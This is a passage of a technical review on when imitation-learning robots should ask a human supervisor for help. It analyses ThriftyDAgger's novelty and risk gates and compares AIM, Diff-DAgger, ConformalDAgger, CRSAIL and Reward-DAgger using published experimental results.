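Novelty alone doesn't solve this problem, because the robot has seen the ring go over the peg in every successful demonstration. Hoque and colleagues call such moments bottlenecks, and their other examples are moving a fork close to someone's mouth and putting an object on a shelf without disturbing the objects around it. ThriftyDAgger therefore also estimates whether the robot will complete the task.

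### Novelty and risk

Novelty is the variance among the actions an ensemble proposes, as in EnsembleDAgger, averaged over the components of the action. The ensemble has five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the supervisor's data.

Risk is one minus an estimated chance of success:

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) estimates the probability that the robot will eventually complete the task if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. A separate network learns this estimate from recorded steps. If s′ is the state that follows s, the training target for Q(s, a) is

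- 1, if the task is complete in s,
- γ × Q(s′, the policy's action in s′), otherwise.

Training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and this target. The value of 1 at the goal raises the estimate for the step before it, then the step before that, and so on back to the start. States from which the robot usually gets stuck receive little of this value. The discount factor γ is 0.9999, so Q is still 0.99 when success is certain and 100 steps away.

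The target uses the policy's next action even when the supervisor was in control at that step, so Q estimates how well the robot, rather than the supervisor, would do from there.

This requires a computer that can recognise when the task is complete, and examples of the robot working alone. In the ring-and-peg simulation, the robot made ten unaided attempts every 2,000 training steps. A real robot that routed a cable made five every 500 steps, or about 15 in a training run with 21 regular episodes. With a real robot, somebody usually has to reset the scene after each attempt, and the burden formula doesn't count that work.

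The risk estimate doesn't have to be precise, since it only has to separate risky states from the rest. But large errors would lead to missed or unnecessary requests, and *Physical AI* notes that the method depends on accurate estimates of both novelty and risk.

### From one number to four thresholds

The supervisor chooses a budget α between 0 and 1. The code's instructions, also by Hoque and colleagues, define α as the target ratio of switches to autonomous actions. With α = 0.01, the robot should call the supervisor about once per hundred actions it performs by itself. The system recalculates its four thresholds after every episode.

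| Decision | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Call the supervisor if either score is above its threshold | Novelty | Exceeded in a share α of the states the robot has visited |
| | Risk | Exceeded in a share α of the states the robot has visited |
| Return control if both scores are below their thresholds | Squared distance between the robot's and the supervisor's actions | Average over the supervisor's states, after training |
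| | Risk | Median over the states the robot has visited |

Suppose the robot has visited 1,000 states and α is 0.01. The system sorts the 1,000 risk values and sets the call threshold just below the ten highest, for example at 0.62. It does the same for novelty. If the robot's ring catches on the edge of the peg and the risk rises to 0.70, the robot calls the supervisor. Once the supervisor has freed the ring, the risk may fall to 0.30. That is too low to trigger a new call, but the supervisor keeps control until the risk is below the median, here 0.20, and the robot's proposed action is close to the supervisor's.

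The average discrepancy suits people better as a return threshold than a small fixed number. In the last section's example, a person's joint angle varies with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the robot always chooses the person's average angle, the average discrepancy, measured as squared distance, is 4. The robot therefore passes whenever the person is within 2 degrees of their average, which is 68 per cent of the time. With five such joints, it passes 58 per cent of the time. With the fixed threshold of 1 degree, it passed 38 per cent of the time with one joint and less than 1 per cent with five.

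The risk condition is much stricter. By definition, half of the states the robot has visited are at or above the median risk, and it can't regain control in any of them. This leads to long interventions. Hoque and colleagues point out that a designer can change the length by choosing another quantile, but they didn't test this.

### Threading the ring

In the ring-and-peg experiment, a person controlled a simulated arm through a keyboard. The robot had to grasp a ring from a random starting position and thread it over a fixed peg within 175 actions. Each interactive method started with the same 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps, counting both the robot's and the person's. Behaviour cloning received 15 extra demonstrations instead of this interactive training. ThriftyDAgger had a budget of 1 per cent. One further version of it left out novelty, and another left out risk.

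| Method | Successes without help, out of 100 | Interventions during training | Human actions during training | Actions per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | none | 1,317 (extra demonstrations) | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 334 | 1,540 | 4.6 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 82 | 996 | 12 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 124 | 1,705 | 14 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 60 | 2,555 | 43 |
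| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 87 | 936 | 11 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 84 | 4,153 | 49 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, ahead even of the human-gated HG-DAgger. If those two policies were equally good, a difference of 16 successes or more would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. That calculation accounts only for chance variation in the 100 test attempts. Each method had a single training run, so the results don't show how much its policies would vary between runs.

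ThriftyDAgger also collected 2.4 times as many human actions as HG-DAgger and more than four times as many as LazyDAgger. Hoque and colleagues conclude that ThriftyDAgger's requests were as informative as the interventions an expert would choose, but the extra data might explain some or all of its advantage over HG-DAgger.

The reduced version without novelty collected 2,555 human actions, considerably more than HG-DAgger, yet succeeded only 49 times, so more data isn't enough by itself. The version without risk is harder to interpret. Removing risk also removes the strict condition for returning control, which shortened the average intervention from 49 actions to 11. Its lower success rate could come from missed requests for help at the bottlenecks or from shorter corrections. A version that used risk only for returning control would separate these explanations.

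Hoque and colleagues also tested the trained policies with a person available to help. ThriftyDAgger then succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 18 for the version that didn't use risk and 12 for the version that didn't use novelty. The version that didn't use novelty asked for help only 0.33 times per successful attempt. It probably underestimated the risk in unfamiliar states, where the network had little data to learn from. This is why ThriftyDAgger is meant to rely on risk only in familiar states.

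In a second simulation, the robot had to stack one block on another. ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 52 of 100 attempts, HG-DAgger in 56 and LazyDAgger in 40. A version of ThriftyDAgger that did not use risk succeeded in 31, and one that did not use novelty succeeded in 8. ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger did not carry over to this task, even though it again used the most human actions among the interactive methods and so had more data.

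### How slow must a switch be for ThriftyDAgger to save time?

In successful training episodes of the ring-and-peg task, ThriftyDAgger needed an average of 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions, while LazyDAgger needed 1.46 and 13.2. Each intervention contains two switches, so the cutoff latency is

L* = (43.6 − 13.2) / (2 × (1.46 − 0.88)) ≈ 26.

ThriftyDAgger therefore saves the supervisor time only if a single switch takes longer than about 26 actions. In the three-robot study, which used the same task and keyboard controls, people spent about two seconds at the controls for each action. At that speed, 26 actions take 53 seconds, ten times the takeover studies' high estimate of 5.3 seconds per switch. For a robot that acts 30 times a second, 26 actions would take 0.9 seconds, close to those studies' low estimate.

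As in the comparison with SafeDAgger, the cutoff depends on which episodes one counts. LazyDAgger completed only 37 of its 67 training episodes, while ThriftyDAgger completed 76 of 86, so excluding failed episodes omits more of the help that LazyDAgger needed.

| What is counted | ThriftyDAgger: interventions, human actions | LazyDAgger: interventions, human actions | Cutoff latency per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
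| Average successful episode | 0.88, 43.6 | 1.46, 13.2 | 26 |
| Whole run of 10,000 steps | 84, 4,153 | 82, 996 | none |
| Whole run, divided by tasks completed | 1.11, 54.6 | 2.22, 26.9 | 12 |

Over the whole run, ThriftyDAgger needed slightly more interventions than LazyDAgger and four times as many human actions, so it put a greater burden on the supervisor at any latency. It also needed more interventions in block stacking, with a total of 153 compared with 85 for LazyDAgger. Hoque and colleagues write that ThriftyDAgger made fewer interventions than prior algorithms on both tasks, which is true of SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger but not of LazyDAgger.

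Dividing by completed tasks makes sense if the work done during training is useful in itself, for example if the robot is already assembling products. The cutoff is then about 12 actions, or 25 seconds, which is still far longer than the takeover studies suggest.

The argument for ThriftyDAgger is therefore that the extra human time produces a better policy. With a person available after training, it completed 20 of 20 attempts with 27 interventions and 426 human actions, while LazyDAgger completed 11 of 20 with 30 interventions and 290 actions. ThriftyDAgger needed 1.35 interventions and 21.3 actions per completed task, compared with LazyDAgger's 2.73 and 26.4. Because both figures are lower, it requires less human time per completed task after training, whatever the latency of switching control.

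ThriftyDAgger needed 3,157 more human actions during training, or about an hour and three quarters at two seconds each. If a switch takes 2.4 seconds, the middle estimate, each task completed after training saves the equivalent of about eight human actions. The supervisor would therefore recover the extra time after roughly 400 completed tasks. The true number could be very different, since each method had only 20 test attempts, but the estimate suggests that ThriftyDAgger is better suited to a robot that will repeat one task many times than to one that often has to learn new tasks.

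### Routing a real cable

In a physical test, a da Vinci surgical robot had to lay a red cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. The policy saw only small camera images and chose how far to move the gripper in two directions. It started from 25 demonstrations and trained for 1,500 steps, again with a budget of 1 per cent.

| | Behaviour cloning | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
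| Successes without help, out of 15 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Successes with help available, out of 15 | – | 15 | 15 |
| Interventions during training | – | 31 | 27 |
| Human actions during training | – | 301 | 347 |

The 347 human actions enlarged ThriftyDAgger's dataset by only a quarter, and the robot went from never completing the task to completing it four times out of five. Behaviour cloning received no extra demonstrations this time, so part of the improvement could come from more data of any kind. The difference between 12 and 10 successes could easily be due to chance.

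The cutoff between ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger over the whole run is 46 extra actions divided by eight avoided switches, or 5.8 actions per switch. The operator's movements were converted to one action per second, so the cutoff is 5.8 seconds per switch, slightly above the high estimate. But the formula ignores the time spent watching. At one action per second, an HG-DAgger supervisor has to watch the robot for most of the 25-minute run, while a ThriftyDAgger supervisor has to be at the controls for about six minutes. Including watching time would clearly favour ThriftyDAgger, provided the supervisor has something useful to do when not at the controls.

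The team didn't test LazyDAgger or SafeDAgger on the cable, so only the simulations compare ThriftyDAgger with other robot gates.

### What a budget of 1 per cent limits

In the ring-and-peg task, Hoque and colleagues found that the novelty trigger caused switches at a rate of 1.15 per cent and the risk trigger at 0.79 per cent, and they describe both as roughly within the budget. But each trigger has its own allowance of 1 per cent, and the supervisor has to answer both. If the triggers never fire at the same time, the supervisor can expect up to twice as many requests as they agreed to.

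The totals for whole training runs show what happened with a nominal budget of 1 per cent.

| Task | Requests | Robot actions | Requests per 100 robot actions | Share of all actions by the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring and peg | 84 | 5,847 | 1.4 | 42% |
| Block stacking | 153 | 5,804 | 2.6 | 42% |
| Cable routing | 27 | 1,153 | 2.3 | 23% |

The rate for the ring and peg task is 1.4, lower than the two triggers' combined rate of 1.94, perhaps because steps at which both novelty and risk were too high counted towards both. In the other two tasks, the requests exceeded even twice the budget.

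A quantile of past scores can't guarantee the future rate of requests. The thresholds would have produced the chosen share of high scores in states the robot has already visited, but training changes the policy, which then reaches different states. If someone swaps the ring for a heavier one, most states may look novel and the robot may call far more often than the budget allows. Requests can also be rarer than the chosen share suggests, because scores often stay high for several steps in a row. The supervisor takes over at the first of these steps, so ten high scores may lead to only one request.

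The budget also puts no limit on how long an intervention lasts. If r is the number of requests per robot action and I the average length of an intervention, the human's share of all actions is

r·I / (1 + r·I).

In the ring-and-peg task, the value of *I* was 49. Even if the robot had kept exactly to *r* = 0.01, the supervisor would have performed 0.49/1.49, or about a third, of all actions. To limit the supervisor's total time, a designer would have to control the return threshold as well as the number of calls.

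A budget in robot actions means different things for different robots, just as L does. One request per hundred actions is one every 500 seconds for a robot that takes five seconds per action, but one every 3.3 seconds for a robot that acts 30 times a second. A supervisor who can answer six requests an hour would have to set α at about 0.00006 for the fast robot, and the system would need tens of thousands of past scores to estimate the threshold at all. Every ThriftyDAgger experiment by Hoque and colleagues used 1 per cent, so there is no evidence on how performance changes with α. They suggest lowering it at night, when fewer operators are available, and after training, when the policy is better.

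### Should the request rate be fixed at all?

A fixed quantile always marks some states as the worst, even if the robot could handle all of them. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) criticise ThriftyDAgger for this. In a simple driving simulation with a straight road, a row of traffic cones and a roadblock, their version of ThriftyDAgger kept asking for help along the whole row, including in states it had often visited. Li and colleagues (2026) also found that ThriftyDAgger often asked for help during runs that were going well.

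Cai and colleagues' alternative, AIM, learns a score that is high when the robot's action differs from the expert's and falls as the two actions become more similar. They compared AIM with ThriftyDAgger in two simulations, allowing the expert to act or watch for at most 2,000 steps. In a driving task, the AIM policy succeeded in 82 per cent of tests and ThriftyDAgger's in 58 per cent. In a task that required finding a way through four rooms, the figures were 63 and 42 per cent. The experts were programs, so the study did not measure effects on people.

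AIM does not fully avoid the problem it was designed to solve, because it also uses a fixed quantile. It calls the expert when its score is among the highest 5 per cent for states the robot has visited. In the four rooms, the expert took 9 per cent of all steps with AIM and 27 per cent with ThriftyDAgger, but in the driving task it took 24 per cent with AIM and 21 per cent with ThriftyDAgger. The expert did no less of the driving with AIM, so AIM's better driving policy seems to come from asking for help at more useful moments.

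Another option is to fix how many failures are acceptable and let the number of requests follow. In *ASkDAgger*, Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) have the robot show the teacher its plan when it asks for help. The teacher accepts or rejects the plan, and the system uses these answers to estimate how often plans fail at each level of uncertainty. The user can then set a sensitivity of, for example, 90 per cent, meaning that the robot should ask for help with 18 of every 20 plans that would fail. As the robot improves, fewer plans fail and the level of uncertainty at which it asks can rise. The system also asks about a few plans at random, which presumably reveals failures among plans the robot is sure of. Reviewing plans takes time, so the researchers recommend the method for decisions such as where to grasp an object, not for every small movement of an arm.

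ConformalDAgger, introduced in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), guarantees how often the supervisor's actions will fall outside an interval in the long run, but not how many requests the robot will make. The system puts this interval around each action the robot proposes, and the robot asks for help when the interval is wide. The interval widens when the supervisor's action falls outside it and narrows slightly when the action falls inside. If each widening is nine times as large as each narrowing, the interval settles where one action in ten falls outside. The share of actions that fall outside approaches the chosen level even if the supervisor changes how they do the task, but the number of requests can then rise without limit. Zhao and colleagues also caution that real deployments are finite, while the guarantee concerns the long run.

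A robot on a budget also needs to consider whether the supervisor can fix the problem. ThriftyDAgger's risk is high whenever the robot is likely to fail, even if the ring has fallen where no person could retrieve it with the arm. *When and What to Teach* (2026), which trains software agents to use websites, estimates from past outcomes whether the teacher could solve the current problem. A robot could similarly compare its own chance of success with the supervisor's and call for help where the supervisor's advantage is largest. This is close to Banik and Hovakimyan's rule for switching control.

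## How do current robot policies recognise that they need help?

ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by comparing the outputs of five small networks. Many robots in 2026 run on much larger diffusion or VLA policies. A diffusion policy generates a short sequence of actions by starting with random numbers and repeatedly removing what it has learned to recognise as noise. Some VLA policies produce their actions in the same way. Ensembles of such policies need a lot of computation and can give misleading signals, and a threshold chosen for one version of a policy may not suit the next.

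### Why ensembles and old thresholds cause trouble

In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) measured how long it took to update a robot's policy on a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. Updating a single diffusion policy and its gate took 0.54 hours. With an ensemble of five policies, the update took 7.8 times as long, or more than four hours.

Ensembles are also less reliable when a task has several good solutions. Suppose a robot has to get round a circular obstacle, and half of the demonstrations go clockwise and half anticlockwise. Where the routes part, some networks choose one direction and some the other, so the variance is high even though the state is familiar and either direction would work. If the training data contain many such choices, disagreement is normally high, and an unfamiliar state may not stand out. Lee and colleagues suspect that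 this happened when two programs that rotated the block in opposite directions took turns supervising. The ensemble then asked for help in only 29 per cent of the runs that failed.

Retraining also causes problems, because it changes the policy's actions and any score computed from them. When Li and colleagues tested Reward-DAgger in simulation, they collected 50 new attempts after every round just to retrain or recalibrate three of the competing gates. They left these three out of their real-robot experiments, where 20 attempts per round gave very unstable thresholds. New tasks can also make a threshold unreliable. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that reads a VLA policy's internal signals. They set its threshold to give false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, but on new tasks the rate was 26.5 per cent.

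### Learning when a person would step in

AIM, the method that outperformed ThriftyDAgger in simulated driving, replaces the ensemble with one extra network. The network estimates how likely a person would be to step in if the robot took a certain action. Cai and colleagues train it on states in which the supervisor has acted, using two rules:

- The supervisor's own action gets a target score of −1.
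- The action that the current policy proposes gets a target score of +1 if its squared distance from the supervisor's action is above a threshold.

Suppose the supervisor steered at 0.1, the policy proposes 0.5 and the threshold is 0.05. The squared distance is 0.16, which is above the threshold, so the proposal gets a target of +1. If the policy later learns to propose 0.2, the squared distance is 0.01 and the proposal no longer gets that target. Its score then tends to fall towards −1, the target for the supervisor's nearby action.

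The network also learns to give a high score to actions that lead to high-scoring states, which lets the robot ask for help before it makes a mistake. Without this part, the driving policy succeeded in 57 per cent of tests instead of 82. Policies trained from scratch on only the data that AIM had requested did about as well as policies trained on data from a human-gated method.

Cai and colleagues wrote the intervention rule that the network imitates, though they describe it as the human's. The rule assumes that a person steps in whenever the robot's action differs enough from what they would do, and the programs that played the supervisor followed it exactly. A real person might ignore a harmless difference, or take over because another car looks about to turn. AIM's driving policy also received 259 sensor readings instead of camera images, so the experiments don't show how well the method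 would work with a VLA policy.

### Using the noise that a diffusion policy removes

A diffusion policy already contains a possible measure of familiarity. During training, the system adds random noise to a demonstrated action, and the network tries to work out what was added. Its error is called the denoising loss. Diff-DAgger applies the same test to the robot's own plans:

1. The policy proposes a sequence of actions.
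2. The system adds noise to the sequence in many different ways, typically 512, and averages the network's error.
3. It compares this average with the errors on the training data. The threshold is usually the level that only 1 per cent of the training examples exceed.
4. If the error stays above the threshold for a set number of checks in a row, usually two, the supervisor takes over and finishes the episode.

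The network was trained on actions like those on both routes round the circular obstacle, so it can remove the noise accurately on either one, and the choice of route doesn't trigger a request for help.

Requiring two high errors in a row prevents many false alarms. If each check had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a run with 30 checks would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one, but only about a 0.3 per cent chance of two in a row. In practice, errors are correlated from one check to the next, so the benefit is smaller. Waiting for the second high error also delays the request for help.

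Lee and colleagues ran policies without human help and recorded when each gate would have triggered a request for it. The policies succeeded about half the time. The table shows how many failing runs each gate caught and, in brackets, how many successful runs it would have interrupted.

| Simulated task | Diff-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | 88% (23%) | 81% (69%) | 95% (79%) |
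| Push a block, one supervisor | 83% (8%) | 100% (89%) | 100% (98%) |
| Push a block, two supervisors | 100% (48%) | 29% (10%) | 58% (34%) |
| Plug in a charger | 68% (18%) | 22% (73%) | 26% (69%) |

When one supervisor had taught the pushing task, ThriftyDAgger would have asked for help in nearly every run. Diff-DAgger separated good runs from bad ones much better, though with two supervisors it would still have interrupted almost half of the successful runs. The comparison used the same threshold settings for all three gates, which may not have suited the two older gates. The charger results also contain an error, because the accuracies reported alongside these rates are mathematically impossible.

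He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, use the denoising process differently. Their system picks positions close to the robot's gripper and computes the noise that the policy would remove at each one. The results are arrows that point towards where the policy wants the gripper to go. The system groups arrows with similar directions and calculates

uncertainty = D + α·V.

V is the spread within the groups, weighted by a constant α. D is the average of 1 − cos θ over all pairs of groups, where θ is the angle between the two groups' average directions. Two groups at right angles give D = 1, and two that point in opposite directions give D = 2. The robot asks for help when its uncertainty is above the 95th percentile for validation examples.

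This gate is designed to react to the choices that Diff-DAgger ignores. In one simulated task, the robot had learned to open three drawers but had no information about which one to open. It asked for help when it had to choose, the person steered it towards the right drawer, and it did the rest alone. Whether a robot should ask at such a point depends on whether the person cares which option it picks. For example, the person may accept either route round an obstacle but need something that is in only one of the drawers.

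He and colleagues compared how many steps of human control each method needed to succeed every time.

| Average human steps per attempt | Lift an unfamiliar object | Stack cups | Open the right drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' method | 16.9 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Diff-DAgger | 30.2 | 32.0 | 16.0 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 33.5 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| Person does the whole task | 76.6 | 147.8 | 114.8 |

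These figures count steps and leave out switches. Each request gives the person four steps of control, so 16.9 steps are about four requests. These form one intervention with two switches if they follow directly on one another, but involve more than eight switches if they are spread out. For a robot that acts five times a second, the middle estimate from the takeover studies is L = 12, which would put the burden between 41 and 118, compared with 101 for a person who takes over once and does the whole task. The method may therefore save most of the person's time or none of it, depending on how the requests are spaced.

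*VR-DAgger* (2026) collects corrections after each failed attempt instead of requesting help during it. It estimates uncertainty by running one policy several times with random parts switched off, then gives the person short clips of the most uncertain moments to correct.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting thresholds with a guarantee that holds under certain assumptions. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) uses it to decide which states an expert should label. The paper's method, CRSAIL, scores each state by its distance from the fifth-nearest state that the expert has already labelled, so unfamiliar states score higher.

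The system sets the threshold by running the initial policy without help and sorting the scores of the N visited states in ascending order. If the designer wants queries in at most a fraction α of states, the threshold is the score with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With N = 999 and α = 0.1, this is the 900th score.

The guarantee requires the new state to be exchangeable with the 999 old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 states are equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. A learning robot breaks this assumption because each state resembles the one before and because retraining changes which states the robot reaches. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the guarantee as an idealised reference.

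CRSAIL's results show that the actual query rate can be far from α. The team set α to 0.93 or 0.95, which would nominally mean labelling almost every state. On three simulated tasks, however, CRSAIL requested only 3, 28 and 37 per cent as many labels as DAgger, which labels every state. As the expert labelled more states, the robot encountered unfamiliar ones less often. The team deliberately kept the original threshold, because recalculating it, as ThriftyDAgger does, would have held the query rate roughly constant.

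An old threshold can therefore still be useful if it is set on distance from the expert's data, because that distance means the same thing after the policy changes. Disagreement between networks may mean something different once they are retrained. Compared with ThriftyDAgger, CRSAIL needed 65 and 56 per cent fewer labels on two tasks but 33 per cent more on the third, which used a hopping robot that often fell over under the expert's control.

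CRSAIL collects labels only after each episode, so nobody has to take over a moving robot. But a human expert would have to label actions without being in control, which people do poorly. The experiments used programs as experts and states made up of 9 to 23 numbers. A useful distance between camera images is much harder to define.

ConformalDAgger, the method by Zhao and colleagues that adjusts an interval around the robot's action, does not need exchangeability. Its guarantee is weak over short periods, however. Suppose the largest possible error is 1 and the interval adjusts with a step size γ of 0.1. Even if the supervisor provides an action at every one of T steps, the share of actions outside the interval can differ from the chosen level by up to

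(1 + γ) / (γT) = 11/T.

Over 100 steps, the actual level could be 21 per cent when the chosen level is 10 per cent. The method resets the interval at the start of each episode, so it cannot narrow this gap over a longer run.

The adjustment is most useful when the supervisor changes how they do the task. In a simulation where the supervisor began placing a cup somewhere else, the share of steps with human input rose from about 20 to 60 per cent with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30 per cent with EnsembleDAgger. The team saw a similar pattern with a real robot and a diffusion policy when a person switched from wiping a whiteboard in straight lines to wiping it in a zigzag. When the supervisor's strategy stayed the same, ConformalDAgger had no clear advantage. Its guarantee does not cover how often the robot will fail.

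### Watching the task instead of the policy

Reward-DAgger checks whether the task is progressing, regardless of how the policy works. A separate pretrained model, Robometer-4B, compares the camera images with a written instruction such as "stack the red block on top of the blue block" and scores progress from 0 to 1. The gate then checks the scores for two patterns.

| | Short window | Long window |
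|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect lost progress, such as a dropped object | Detect a lack of progress, such as repeated missed grasps |
| Length | Last 75 scores | Last 225 scores |
| Calls for help if | The correlation between score and time is below −0.9, and the latest score is at least 0.05 below the window's highest | The correlation between score and time is below 0 |

The gate uses rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. The correlation is +1 if the scores always rise, −1 if they always fall, and about 0 if they have no trend. A steady fall from 0.60 to 0.50 triggers the short window. A steady fall from 0.60 to 0.59 has the same correlation, but the drop is too small to matter.

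Li and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures a gate catches and the share of successes it leaves alone. With settings tuned for each task, Reward-DAgger reached at least 0.96 on all four simulated tasks, higher than any of the five other gates. They also chose one group of settings using four tasks and applied it unchanged to two others. Balanced accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on one and 0.4 higher on the other than with settings tuned for those two tasks. Settings chosen on only one task transferred less reliably.

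The team used the same settings for four tasks on a real robot arm with a VLA policy. In each of two rounds, a person supplied 1,500 corrective actions. The table gives the success rate without help, with ROHE per episode in brackets. ROHE is higher when the robot succeeds with less help.

| Task | Before training | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% (0.64) | 55% (0.51) | 70% (0.60) |
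| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% (0.59) | 25% (0.42) | 40% (0.48) |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% (0.65) | 50% (0.53) | 30% (0.53) |
| Take a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket | 75% | 90% (0.77) | 80% (0.56) | 80% (0.77) |

Each success rate comes from 20 attempts. Across the four tasks, Reward-DAgger's final policies succeeded 51 times out of 80, Diff-DAgger's 44 times and ThriftyDAgger's 42 times. If Reward-DAgger's and ThriftyDAgger's policies were equally good, a difference this large would occur about one time in six. The results are encouraging, but they don't establish that Reward-DAgger trains better policies.

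The ROHE values suggest that Reward-DAgger asks for help more sensibly than ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger. Those two each scored below 0.5, the value for always handing over to a perfect supervisor, in three of their twelve measurements across tasks and rounds, while Reward-DAgger never scored below 0.53. This fits what Li and colleagues observed: ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often asked for help during successful runs, especially in the early rounds, and Reward-DAgger rarely did. But nobody took over in the attempts used for these scores. When the robot asked for help, an observer judged whether a person could still have rescued the task, and recorded a success if so.

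The gate also depends on the progress model. Robometer's training data included the first three real tasks or similar ones, though the method also worked on the fourth. When the team used a different progress model, the final success rate fell from 80 to 70 per cent for stacking blocks and from 40 to 25 per cent for the marker. Running a second large model also takes time, so the team computed a score only at every fourth step on the real robot.

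### False alarms and late alarms

Reward-DAgger can be slow to ask for help. The simulated robot acts 20 times a second, so the long window covers 11 seconds and can't trigger a request until that time has passed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may keep missing its grasp for several seconds before the gate reacts. Shorter windows or looser thresholds would trigger requests sooner but also cause more false alarms, each of which would switch control to the supervisor unnecessarily.

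Their tests show how much the extra accuracy delays the request for help. The table gives the earliest average time at which the gate triggered a request in failing runs, with settings chosen to reach each level of balanced accuracy. Times are measured from the start of a 40-second attempt, and a missed failure counts as 40 seconds.

| Simulated task | Accuracy at least 0.80 | At least 0.90 | At least 0.95 |
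|---|---|---|---|
| Task 0 | 7.4 s | 9.0 s | 15.6 s |
| Task 1 | 8.0 s | 10.4 s | 12.1 s |
| Task 4 | 8.2 s | 11.2 s | 15.1 s |
| Task 6 | 8.6 s | 13.9 s | 17.9 s |

Raising balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 delays the average request by four to nine seconds. The delay matters if the robot can no longer recover by then. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues studied when recovery is still possible by restarting simulated robot runs from many saved points. In 66 failed runs by one VLA policy, only 14 contained any point from which the policy had a good chance of succeeding by itself. With a scripted recovery movement, in which the robot backed off before trying again, the number rose to 33. The median last such point was step 64 of 220, but a simple monitor for lack of movement raised its alarm at step 133 on average. A person could probably rescue more of these runs than the script could, and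 at later points, but the study didn't test this.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what a correct alarm saves. If p is the share of attempts that would fail without help, d the share of those failures that the gate catches, S the average saving from catching one and F the cost of a false alarm, the gate breaks even when the share of successful attempts it interrupts is

f = p·d·S / ((1 − p)·F).

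Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived a version of this formula for a robot that stops and starts again after every alarm. They assumed that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth as much as a reset. For one policy, p was 0.137, and even a gate that immediately recognised every failing attempt could interrupt at most about 3 per cent of the successful ones. The limit for the actual monitor was 1 per cent, but it interrupted 7 per cent.

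A person who takes over doesn't throw away the attempt, so human help can justify many more false alarms. Suppose a takeover costs the person 15 seconds, a failed attempt costs them 60 seconds of clearing up, p is 0.2 and d is 0.9. If they rescue 80 per cent of the attempts that would have failed, the average saving is 0.8 × 60 − 15 = 33 seconds. The gate then breaks even at a false alarm rate of

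0.2 × 0.9 × 33 / (0.8 × 15) = 50 per cent.

If late alarms reduce the rescue rate to 40 per cent, the limit drops to 14 per cent, so a gate that raises alarms late must be more accurate to be worth having. The limit also falls as the robot improves. It is 10 per cent if the rescue rate stays at its original value but only one attempt in twenty fails. A gate that helps early in training can waste the supervisor's time later, even if its false alarm rate stays the same.

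This calculation leaves out what the robot learns. Lee and colleagues consider missed failures worse than false alarms, because an unnecessary takeover still produces an ordinary demonstration, while a missed failure can take the robot far from any useful state. That is a reason to accept more false alarms during training than afterwards, if the supervisor has time to answer them.

*TimelyDAgger* (2026) notes that research on robot gates has rarely treated the timing of a takeover separately from whether the robot needs help. A gate can give earlier warnings by estimating the risk of an action before the robot carries it out. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does this with two networks, one trained to recognise failures in camera images and the other to predict what a proposed action will lead to. Such a gate could warn the supervisor before a cup falls, while Reward-DAgger has to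 wait until the progress score drops.

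## When should an intervention start and end for the robot to learn most?

The start and end of an intervention determine what the robot can learn from it. Suppose a robot can open a drawer but often knocks over the cup inside. If the supervisor takes over before the drawer is open, part of the recording shows something the robot can already do. If they wait until the cup has fallen, the recording shows how to pick up a fallen cup but not how to grasp a standing one. If they keep control until the drawer is closed again, they may also record a step the robot didn't need to be shown.

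### Learning from a person's timing

HG-DAgger trains only on the person's actions and discards the robot's. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue that people tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as pushing a pod into a coffee machine, and hand control back once it is through. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, therefore gives the person's actions extra weight by drawing half of every training batch from them and half from the robot's actions. With 1,000 human actions and 9,000 robot actions, each human action counts nine times as much as a robot action. The method keeps the robot's actions so that the new policy continues to reach the states for which it has corrections.

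The team compared three ways of training on the same recordings, which one operator made while a simulated robot threaded a rod through a ring. Discarding the robot's actions gave a success rate of 75 per cent, keeping them without extra weighting gave 80, and equal weighting gave 87. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the difference between 75 and 80 could be chance. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, equal weighting raised success from 70 to 86 per cent, again on data collected with HG-DAgger.

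Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also use what happened just before the takeover. Their system, Sirius, ignores the robot's last 15 actions, about two seconds, because that is how long their operator took to react to a mistake. Human corrections make up half of the training examples, and the original demonstrations keep their natural share. Each example's weight is the share its group should have divided by the share it does have:

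| Group | Share of the record | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
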